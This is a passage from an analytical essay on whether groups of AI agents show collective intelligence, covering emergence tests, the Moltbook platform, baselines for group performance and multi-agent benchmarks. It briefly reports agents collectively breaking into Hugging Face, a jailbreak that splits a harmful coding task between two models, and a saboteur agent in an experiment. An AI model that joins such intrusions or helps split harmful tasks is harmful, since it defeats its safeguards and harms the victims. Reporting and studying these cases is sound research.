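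Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. After thousands of moves it begins to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. A wall-following robot described by Luc Steels, who called its behaviour emergent, fails the test because anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can work out that it will travel along walls.

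Ronald and colleagues concede the obvious objection that surprise depends on the observer. They write that simulated flocking was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer passes, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. The simulated birds still follow the same three rules. To make the test more consistent, they ask how long the surprise lasts once the observer has thought about the design, and suggest that observers record their expectations in advance. Recording expectations is good advice for any judge, but a cleverer observer would still find fewer things emergent.

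Langton's ant passes the test but is no more intelligent than a glider in the Game of Life, so passing does not show that a system is intelligent. The test also covers only engineered systems, which excludes ant colonies, and it suits AI agents poorly. The second condition seems to require a full understanding of the system's inner workings, which nobody has for a language model. And if the agents are instructed to build a working program together and they do so, the designer and the observer are using the same language.

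### Who has to prove what

Starting from odds of 1 to 50 puts most of the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. Students of animal minds have argued about whether this is fair since 1894, when the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published the rule now called Morgan's canon. Under this rule, researchers should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. When a dog learns to open a latched gate with its nose, trial and error may be enough to explain this, without supposing that the dog understands latches. Applied to groups, the canon would favour pooling, or one capable member, over a group mind as the explanation.

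Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, shows that people use the canon in several ways. Some accept the lower explanation whenever the evidence fits both. Others withhold judgement on the higher one until they have ruled out the lower. Fitzpatrick rejects both practices. Scientists can be too quick to accept lower explanations as well as higher ones. For much of the 20th century, many took it for granted that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. Fitzpatrick's own rule, which applies equally to higher and lower explanations, is to endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. He gives the example of Karl von Frisch, who needed decades to establish that honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees simply follow the scent of returning foragers. If von Frisch had followed the canon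 and accepted it, he might never have discovered the dance language.

Sober argues in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that logic alone can't justify the canon. If every animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, an animal can't be more likely to have the higher than the lower, just as a basket can't be more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. But the canon is about whether the animal has *only* the lower faculty, and logic doesn't make exactly one apple more likely than exactly two. For that we would need to have counted the apples in many baskets, or to have a well-supported theory of how people fill them. Sober finds neither kind of support for the canon. Nor does anyone have a list of groups already sorted into intelligent and unintelligent, so starting odds of 1 to 50 are a judgement. People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree on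 a likelihood ratio. After an observation with a ratio of 10, someone who began at 1 to 5,000 should move to 1 to 500.

Morgan based his canon on an evolutionary argument. He assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. A higher faculty that added nothing to what the lower one could do would therefore not have evolved. Sober used to think this argument failed, but in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) call it a good one given Morgan's assumptions, though they don't set out to defend the canon itself. The argument might carry over to ant colonies, which natural selection has shaped, but it is much harder to apply to a market or to a dozen AI agents that a company recently put together.

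Many people defend the canon on the grounds that lower explanations are simpler, but simplicity can also favour the group. Sober recommends a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log(probability of the existing data under the best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, so the formula penalises complexity. Suppose one model treats the dozen agents as a single agent and has 3 parameters, while another describes each agent separately and has 36. The second model scores higher only if its better fit adds more than 33 to the first term. But the score estimates predictive accuracy, not truth, and Sober notes that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. A high score for the single-agent model would therefore support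 only the functional claim that treating the group as one agent predicts what it does.

### Enough to believe and enough to act

Some people who worry about AI want to act on much weaker evidence than this. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) called discussions of emergent phenomena among advanced AI agents "quite speculative". They knew of no case in which agents built on language models had formed a collective agent, but they wrote before July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. They still called for tests of dangerous emergent behaviour in groups of agents, and wrote that the risks from such groups in general urgently needed to be evaluated and prepared for.

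This is consistent, because believing a claim and guarding against it take different amounts of evidence. A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of agents will cause a loss of 20 if it has a goal of its own, and that monitoring the group costs 1 and would prevent the loss. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability of such a goal exceeds 1 in 20, or odds of 1 to 19. It is not worthwhile at the starting odds of 1 to 50, but it is at 1 to 5, the odds after the group has kept to its aim without its coordinator, even though the claim is still probably false. Shutting the group down at a cost of 10 would require a probability above one half.

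A precaution may also depend on a weaker claim than the one in dispute. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adversary splits a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that refuses less often. Individual models produced vulnerable computer code in less than 3% of attempts, but the combination did so in 43%. Preventing this requires evidence only about the pair's performance, not about whether the pair has a goal.

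The danger in acting early is that people may later treat the precaution as a sign that the claim was true. Summerfield and colleagues, writing about whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, ask for more rigorous evidence because they take the risk seriously and expect such claims to influence policy.

Surprise is a poor reason to believe that a group is intelligent but a much better reason for caution, because an engineer who can't explain why a system works is also badly placed to predict when it will fail. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, proposed that any product containing technology that passes their emergence test should trigger a strict review of how the company tests it before launch. Surprise depends on the observer, but that doesn't matter for this purpose if the observer is the engineer responsible.

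## Checking whether people or a single component did the work

Suppose that a dozen AI agents, left running over a weekend, publish a manifesto that nobody seems to have asked for. Before asking whether the group has a goal, a judge should find out who wrote the manifesto. Access logs show which account posted it and who else could have used that account. The timing of the posts may show whether a person was typing, and the agents' instructions may mention manifestos. Running the other agents again without the author can show whether they would produce another one. An accidental interruption, such as an outage that locks out the owners, can also serve as an experiment.

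This check is much easier with complete logs. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied a small public wiki where agents that OpenAI was testing passed one another answers. The server had kept every edit, even on pages the moderator later deleted, so De Marzo and colleagues could work out what each agent could have seen before it wrote. Researchers had much poorer records for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that many people in early 2026 took as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

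### What people saw on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr opened Moltbook in late January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that starts a language model on a schedule, gives it files describing its character and tasks, and lets it act.

Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness. They had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and moulting, and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. They also seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, was almost as impressed.

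Moltbook failed the first check, which was on access. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The database showed about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the same flaw let people post as any agent, so the name on a post did not show who had written it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people had staged the famous post about a secret language.

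Meta bought the site in March anyway, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advised on the deal. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

These discoveries discredit particular posts, but the fact that people could pose as agents doesn't tell us how often they did.

### Reading autonomy from the clock

Li tried to answer that question with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. An OpenClaw agent left alone checks Moltbook on a schedule, which at first meant every four hours or more. A person who tells an agent to post does so at any time. Li therefore took regular posting as a sign of autonomy, and measured it with the coefficient of variation:

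CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ average interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed authors who scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those who scored above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 authors had made the five posts needed for a score. Of these, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest scored in between.

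Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six popular themes. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all started with irregular authors. The first anti-human post came from an author with a mid-range score of 0.88, but Li attributed this theme to people too because it almost vanished after a shutdown of the site. Li attributed the agents' habit of writing about "my human" to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The origin of the secret language theme remained unresolved. No theme started with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

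That may be true, but the absence of autonomous originators is weak evidence for it. Only four of the six originators had a score. If 15.3% of scored authors are autonomous, a random sample of four would include no autonomous authors about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The score also measures something narrower than autonomy, because an agent that wakes on schedule still decides whether to post. If it posts at random at a fraction *p* of its check-ins, its score will be about √(1 − *p*), so it will count as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of them. An agent that posts at one check-in in four will score about 0.87 without any human involvement. Some owners ask for such restraint. One rules file reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes an instruction not to post if the agent is uncertain whether a post is necessary,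 accurate and safe.

*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists other innocent causes of irregular timing, including replies to mentions, retries after an error and a closed laptop. Lewis also found direct evidence against human typing in what seems to be one of Li's cases. The earliest post about consciousness in Li's study discussed error correction in several fields, which matches a post by an agent called Dominus. On the same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. A person could not have typed it that fast, but could still have told Dominus what to write about.

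*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting in March. It classed 99 as irregular, yet the typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest agent acted 58,995 times. It counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li counted only posts, so its result doesn't directly contradict Li's. But it does show that software can act very irregularly.

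### The shutdown as a test

Li looked for independent evidence that timing measures human involvement in what the agents wrote and who owned them. Neither promotional language nor the features of an owner's X account had any detectable association with timing. Li interprets this to mean that each measures a different aspect of human involvement. We would also expect this result if timing did not measure human involvement at all, so most of the evidence that it does comes from the shutdown.

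After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li. When it came back on 3 February, owners had to install new credentials for every agent. This looks like a useful natural experiment, because it interrupted all the agents at once for a reason unrelated to their posts. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that agents with people behind them returned first.

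Elsewhere in the same paper, Li reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents, which needed no manual work and so resumed before people did. The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. The order of return did not test the method if either order would have confirmed it.

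The shutdown also made agents look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except for a single 44-hour gap, would score 1.02 and count as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second, but not removing this gap. The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods are 68 hours apart, and Li counts 101 comments by the site's busiest accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whether the shutdown lasted 44 hours or 68.

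The fall in viral themes after the restart is also hard to interpret. Anti-human posts dropped from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, which fits the idea that people had been promoting them. But "my human" posts, which Li does not think people were behind, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than posts about Crustafarianism or consciousness. Fashions fade on any social network, but Li's rule classified almost any theme that had more than halved as probably started by people.

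Timing is much better evidence of coordination between accounts. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, which made up 32% of all comments in the first ten days of Li's data. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do that, so a single script or a small team was probably running all four. Li found that excluding these accounts from the data barely changed the pattern of who commented on whose posts. This is a weaker test than removing them from the site, because other agents could already have read and answered their comments.

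### What the agents had been told

An agent may be carrying out its owner's wishes even if nobody touches it for a week. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that files written by owners set what Moltbook agents believe, how they write and which subjects they take up, though some owners give their agents more freedom than others. An agent with a perfectly regular schedule could be promoting a religion its owner invented. Li's score can't detect this, because the owner wrote the instructions before the agent's first post.

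Every agent on Moltbook also fetched instructions from the platform's server and followed them as a checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments per day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts receiving a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
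| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | Actions on an agent's first day fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160%, and the spam rate nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with an instruction not to post merely because time had passed | Posts per day fell by 48% |

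They call behaviour instruction-driven if it shifted with the files, as the volume of posts did. Behaviour that stayed the same throughout, such as an agreeable tone and near-identical self-descriptions, is what they call model-driven, meaning that it comes from the underlying language models.

This is a good way to look for built-in design, but some of the effects are less certain than they appear. Every agent received each change at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because nearly everything else fell too. The week before the limits on new agents probably included a day with 2.2 million comments, so activity was likely to drop anyway. Behaviour that survived all six changes might also come from the owners' files, which Moltbook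 did not rewrite. Zerhoudi and colleagues put agents' failure to return to their own discussions in both categories.

Steps in the checklist often affected the agents' behavior, but advice in a reference document had little effect. For example, every sample post in the instructions went to a community called "general", and 63% of all posts went there, though most of those were automated cryptocurrency posts. Someone who saw only the posts might have concluded that the agents had chosen to gather there.

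Neither instruction-driven nor model-driven behaviour requires the agents to influence one another. Lewis traced a theme that apparently did spread through such influence. On 29 January, an agent called AI-Noon, whose owners had built Sufi traditions into its instructions, compared error correction to *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars authenticate a saying. Another agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to checking whether software is safe. The word then appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other agents, of which 1,431 mentioned eudaemon_0 and only 34 mentioned AI-Noon. The theme probably came from AI-Noon's owners, a household in Singapore, but the agents seem to have spread it and found a new use for it.

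### Why human-like statistics settle little

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) studied the statistical patterns of activity on Moltbook rather than its source in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, a February paper that they extended in October to cover eight months. They found that Moltbook resembles human social networks in several ways. Most posts receive few comments and a handful receive enormous numbers (a heavy tail). New comments arrive at a rate roughly inversely proportional to a post's age, as on Twitter. But while upvotes on Reddit grow in proportion to comments, on Moltbook they grow more slowly, as the number of comments to the power 0.79.

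Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed Moltbook's first three and a half days and found that the agents' activity had a heavy tail. The number of agents with activity *y* fell roughly as *y* to the power −1.7, so about a fifth as many agents reach ten times any given level of activity. Paths between agents in the network of replies were also short, averaging 2.91 steps. Holtz warns that neither pattern is specific to social interaction. The power-law traffic that Kelly cited as evidence of the Internet's autonomy has the same weakness.

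Simple copying can produce a heavy tail in the number of agents each page attracts. In a model of the wiki that OpenAI's agents used, each newcomer starts a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks a line at random from the latest 100 edits and writes on that page. Writing on a page adds it to that list again, so a recently chosen page is more likely to be chosen again. In the model, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. The simulated agents don't understand the pages or prefer one to another. If copying produces heavy tails about as reliably as a genuine society would, finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely favors either explanation.

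Replies are more informative. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no replies, and that when one agent had replied to a second, the second had replied back only about 20% of the time, compared with 30–70% on some human networks. More than a third of all messages were exact duplicates. Many agents seem to have reacted separately to the same posts and conversed little with each other.

A few automated sources can also dominate the totals. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 0.8% of Moltbook posts as flooded with spam, and those posts held about half of all the comments they had stored. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that 96% of all posts on 9 February were commands for creating units of a cryptocurrency token. Agents complained about the flood in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed it, some of them in communities it had not reached. Feng and colleagues interpret this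 as agents enforcing shared norms, but a language model trained on human forums might complain about spam the first time it saw any. Showing the same posts to a single agent that had never used Moltbook would help show whether the complaints depended on a community.

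## Comparing the group with its best member and with simple pooling

Suppose the logs show that nobody steered the dozen agents and that no single agent did most of the work. Their program passes 80% of its tests. To decide whether working together helped, a judge needs to know what the same agents would have achieved without it. There are four common baselines.

| Baseline | For the dozen agents | What could still explain a better result |
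|---|---|---|
| Average member | The average score when each agent writes the program alone | One good agent did the work, or pooling cancelled out errors |
| Best member | The score of whichever agent does best alone | Pooling of separate attempts |
| Pooling without discussion | The agents work separately, and a vote or an average settles the result | More time and computing power |
| One member with the group's resources | One agent does as much work as all twelve together | Luck, or information that this agent lacked |

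The table orders the baselines roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is only rough because a vote among one expert and eleven novices can easily be worse than the expert alone. Voting also doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as writing a computer program. For these, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recommends instead having several agents write separate drafts, then using one final call to the model to select or combine them.

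Whether a group appears to show emergent intelligence can depend on the baseline. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different language models discuss each question for four rounds and then take a majority vote. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, the teams got 28% right. This was twice the 14% from a vote without discussion, but no better than the 29% from the best single model.

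The paper's headline result is that teams fell short of their experts by up to 41%. For this figure, the "expert" was whichever model was right on each question, which gave a baseline of 47.5% that no single member could match. Even if four people guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time. Compared with the best single model, the teams were at most two percentage points behind on four of the five tests and 10.5 points behind on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems.

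The best member's score can be partly luck. If twelve equally good agents each have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 100-question test, the top scorer will get about 58 right on average. An evaluator should therefore pick the best member using one set of questions and compare it with the group on another.

### How much pooling does unaided

In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Take 11 voters who decide independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

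P(majority right) = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 11 ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 11. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though none of them has learned anything from the others.

The result depends on voters being right more than half the time and making their mistakes independently. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. If each voter is right 60% of the time but all 11 always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 60% of the time. Copies of one language model are somewhere between always making the same mistakes and full independence.

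Averaging numbers works in a similar way. Suppose that the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The average guess is 105, so the group's squared error is only 25. The difference of 350 is exactly the spread of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from 105. This always holds:

group's squared error = average squared error of the members − spread of their guesses

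A group that averages its guesses therefore beats its average member by this measure whenever the members disagree. This follows from arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the group as a whole is intelligent.

The group in this example also beats its best member, whose guess of 110 has a squared error of 100. It would not have done so if the first person had guessed 102 instead of 80. The average would then have been about 112, with a squared error of 152, compared with 4 for the best member. Still, groups beat their best member often enough for this to matter. Three strangers who never meet can be collectively intelligent in the strict sense of outperforming the best of them, although nothing has emerged from their interaction.

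Pooling fails when the members all have the same misleading information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents choose one of four candidates. Every agent sees four criteria that favour the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. An agent that saw everything chose correctly 92.5% of the time, while a vote among five agents with partial views was right 7.7% of the time. In a follow-up with 30 votes, this fell to 1%, as Condorcet's reasoning implies for voters who are usually wrong.

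When the agents debated, they got 18.2% right. That beat the vote by a wide margin, but both scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing. The agents did better, at 24.8%, when the experimenter replaced their messages with irrelevant ones from other puzzles, though those runs also used more computing power. The agents mentioned all their private information in only 6% of the puzzles. All of them ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and agents running on a stronger model might share more.

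### Diversity and ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 that seems to give conditions under which a group will beat its best members. In their model, problem-solvers work in relay, each improving on the previous one's solution until stuck. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, but that whenever a solution could be better, somebody in the population can improve it. Under some further conditions, a large enough group chosen at random will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best individual solvers. Page and many others summarised this as "diversity trumps ability".

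The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial. In the proof, the population is so large that the group of the best solvers consists entirely of copies of the single best one, and they all get stuck in the same places. The random group contains every kind of solver, and the assumptions guarantee that one of them can always make progress. The conclusion is therefore little more than a restatement of the assumptions, and it doesn't show whether real groups meet them. The theorem does fit one real situation well, since a dozen copies of the best available model may get stuck where one copy would. Mixed groups are therefore worth testing, though they won't necessarily do better.

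### A general factor in human groups

The best-known attempt to measure the intelligence of groups borrows a method from intelligence testing instead of using any of these baselines. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single score, general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examined whether the same is true of groups.

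The researchers randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. The groups then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores, and the next accounted for 18%. In a second study with 152 groups, the corresponding figures were 44% and 20%.

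A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers, while the members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Across both studies, this score correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). The collective score was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

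The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. With five unrelated tasks, a factor would account for 20% on average, and chance alone could raise the largest to about 28% by the test Woolley and colleagues used. When they used a method that counts only the variation tasks share, the factor accounted for 31% in the first study and 35% in the second. In the first study it also reflected some tasks much more than others, correlating at 0.86 with the puzzles and 0.80 with a typing task but only 0.38 with brainstorming.

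Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. According to the reply by Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Credé and Howardson concluded that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argued that too many things affect a team, including leadership, communication and decision-making skill, for one factor to predict how well it does. Correlations of this kind can also arise if a few groups barely try at anything, because their low scores on every task will make the tasks look related.

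Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, then reached opposite conclusions. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The way members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill. *g versus c* covered 19 samples and almost the same number of groups, but compared results by who had obtained them. Woolley and people who had worked with her reproduced the factor in every attempt, while all the independent attempts failed partly or completely, though only seven of the samples were independent. The independent researchers may have used different tasks or run the sessions differently, but the factor needs more independent tests because the results depended on who ran the study.

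Researchers also disagree about how much the factor adds to the members' own abilities. A correlation of 0.15 means that the members' average intelligence accounts for about 2% of the differences between groups. *High-performing teams* cites studies by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which individual intelligence accounted for around 80%. If they are right, the collective factor mostly reflects the intelligence of the individual members.

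In the most recent analysis, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) used data from 22 studies and the same number of groups as the 2021 meta-analysis. They found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, called collective memory, attention and reasoning. Even researchers who support the idea have therefore given up part of the original claim, because they no longer find that one score is the best description.

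The remaining claim is that some groups do better than others on several kinds of task, probably partly because of how their members work together. This is useful to an employer, but it does not show that any group was intelligent in the strict sense, because the factor only ranks groups against each other. A group could rank first and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

### AI agents on an equal budget

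Experimenters can apply all four baselines much more easily to AI agents than to people, because they can give a language model exactly the same task many times with no memory of earlier attempts. The strongest baseline matters most here because groups of agents use a lot of computation. Five agents that debate for three rounds call the model 15 times, and a single agent might also do better with 15 calls.

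*Towards a Science of Collective AI* proposes a measure called collaboration gain:

Γ = performance of the group ÷ best performance of a single agent with the same resources

A value above 1 means that collaboration itself helped. But "the same resources" could mean the same amount of money, time, model calls, or tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write). A group working in parallel may finish sooner than one agent but use more money, calls, and tokens.

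Resources don't always have to match exactly. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains, anyone who claims that a group gained from communicating must compare it with a baseline that used at least as many resources. But if a baseline that used fewer resources does as well as the group, this shows that the group gained nothing over the best use of its resources without communication.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies by this rule. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote among the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Across the nine studies, a group beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline was several independent runs. We can't infer from these figures how often groups win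 in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

#### Where groups win and lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison across tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in a group either had a coordinator, discussed as equals, did both, or worked separately and had their results joined at the end.

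| Task | Single agent's success | Best group, relative to single agent | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, the groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly by task. Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, since one agent can study news and regulation while a second reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft doesn't divide naturally. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the materials and made it. In a group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and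 a third did the only necessary work.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds for newer models, groups will lose their advantage on many tasks as individual agents improve, though people will presumably also give agents harder tasks.

The gain in financial analysis is the best evidence here that a group can beat a single agent, but it has two weaknesses. First, Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but they estimate that the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Second, the table shows a 57% gain for groups whose members worked separately, so about seven-tenths of the largest gain needed no communication between members. A single agent told to cover the same three subjects in turn would be a useful further baseline.

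*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of group, allowing the single agent and each group the same number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required several linked facts, such as a person's birthplace and the river that runs through it. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right 41.8% of the time on average, and the best kind of group 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap had almost closed, at 42.6% against 42.3%. The single agent had stopped improving, so more tokens might favour a group.

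They also explain why a single agent should have the advantage. Let *C* be everything the single agent can see, *Y* the correct answer, and *M* the messages that members of a group write after reading *C*. Summarising a text cannot add information about the answer, so

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I(*Y*; *C*) is the amount of information that *C* contains about *Y*. An agent that makes perfect use of *C* will therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

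This argument leaves two ways for a group to win. First, real agents don't make perfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the text with random ones, a group that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent, though the single agent was still ahead when only 30% were replaced. Second, the members may start with different information, so that no single agent sees all of *C*, as is normal in a market or a company. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a group with more information than any of its members could win without reasoning any better.

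*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (autumn 2026) supports the same conclusion. A team with specialised roles scored 1.5 percentage points higher than one agent given the same number of calls, a difference well within chance. With two to three times the computing power, the team only tied with the single agent, at 73.9% each.

*The More the Better?* (2026) gave teams and single agents a financial document to review for errors. With three of the four models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the well-hidden errors. It also raised more false alarms with all four, and used more than twice as many tokens. When missed errors and false alarms were weighted equally, teams and single agents scored within two percentage points of each other. The teams were mainly quicker to object, which any single reviewer can achieve by requiring less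 evidence before objecting. With the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the single agent caught every error, while the team missed two and added 15 false alarms.

#### Why discussion can waste an expert

Pappu and colleagues give the clearest example of a group doing worse than its best member. They used an exercise from organisational psychology in which a team of four imagines being stranded on the Moon and ranks 15 items by their usefulness for survival. One of the four agents received NASA's own reasoning about the items. The team's ranking had 79% more error than that agent's own, and 82% more when the other agents were told who the expert was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

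The transcripts showed that teams fell behind their experts because they compromised instead of deferring. In one case, an expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because spacesuits already control temperature. A colleague agreed that these were valid points but proposed moving the heater up the list anyway, as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams fell further behind their experts. Compromising also protected teams when Pappu and colleagues instructed one agent to sabotage the ranking, because the others diluted that agent's views too. The models were small and older, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and later ones may be better at deferring to an expert.

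### The Superminds Test

All these groups were small, and a researcher had told them what to do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, asked whether collective intelligence arises by itself in a very large population that nobody organises. They chose Moltbook, which by then had more than two million registered agents. Their definition is the strict one:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

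Here fᵢ(x) is what agent *i* produces alone on task *x*, and g is what the group produces when its members interact in manner I. The definition also rules out any hierarchy or procedure that someone imposes on the group.

Li and colleagues planted posts from agents that looked like ordinary users. Each post set a task whose answer the researchers knew, and they did not intervene in the discussion that followed. This is a much better method than collecting impressive posts, because the group could clearly pass or fail. The tasks formed three tiers, each meant to test something that the tier above requires.

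| Tier | What the planted posts asked for | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the other replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Joint reasoning | The answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 4 questions; a correct discussion as a whole on 3 |
| II. Information synthesis | The answer to a school arithmetic problem, with the facts scattered over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 17 comments, of which 12 attempted an answer and 11 were right |
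| III. Basic interaction | The next number in a count | 50 | 70% | 17 comments, of which 6 continued the count correctly |

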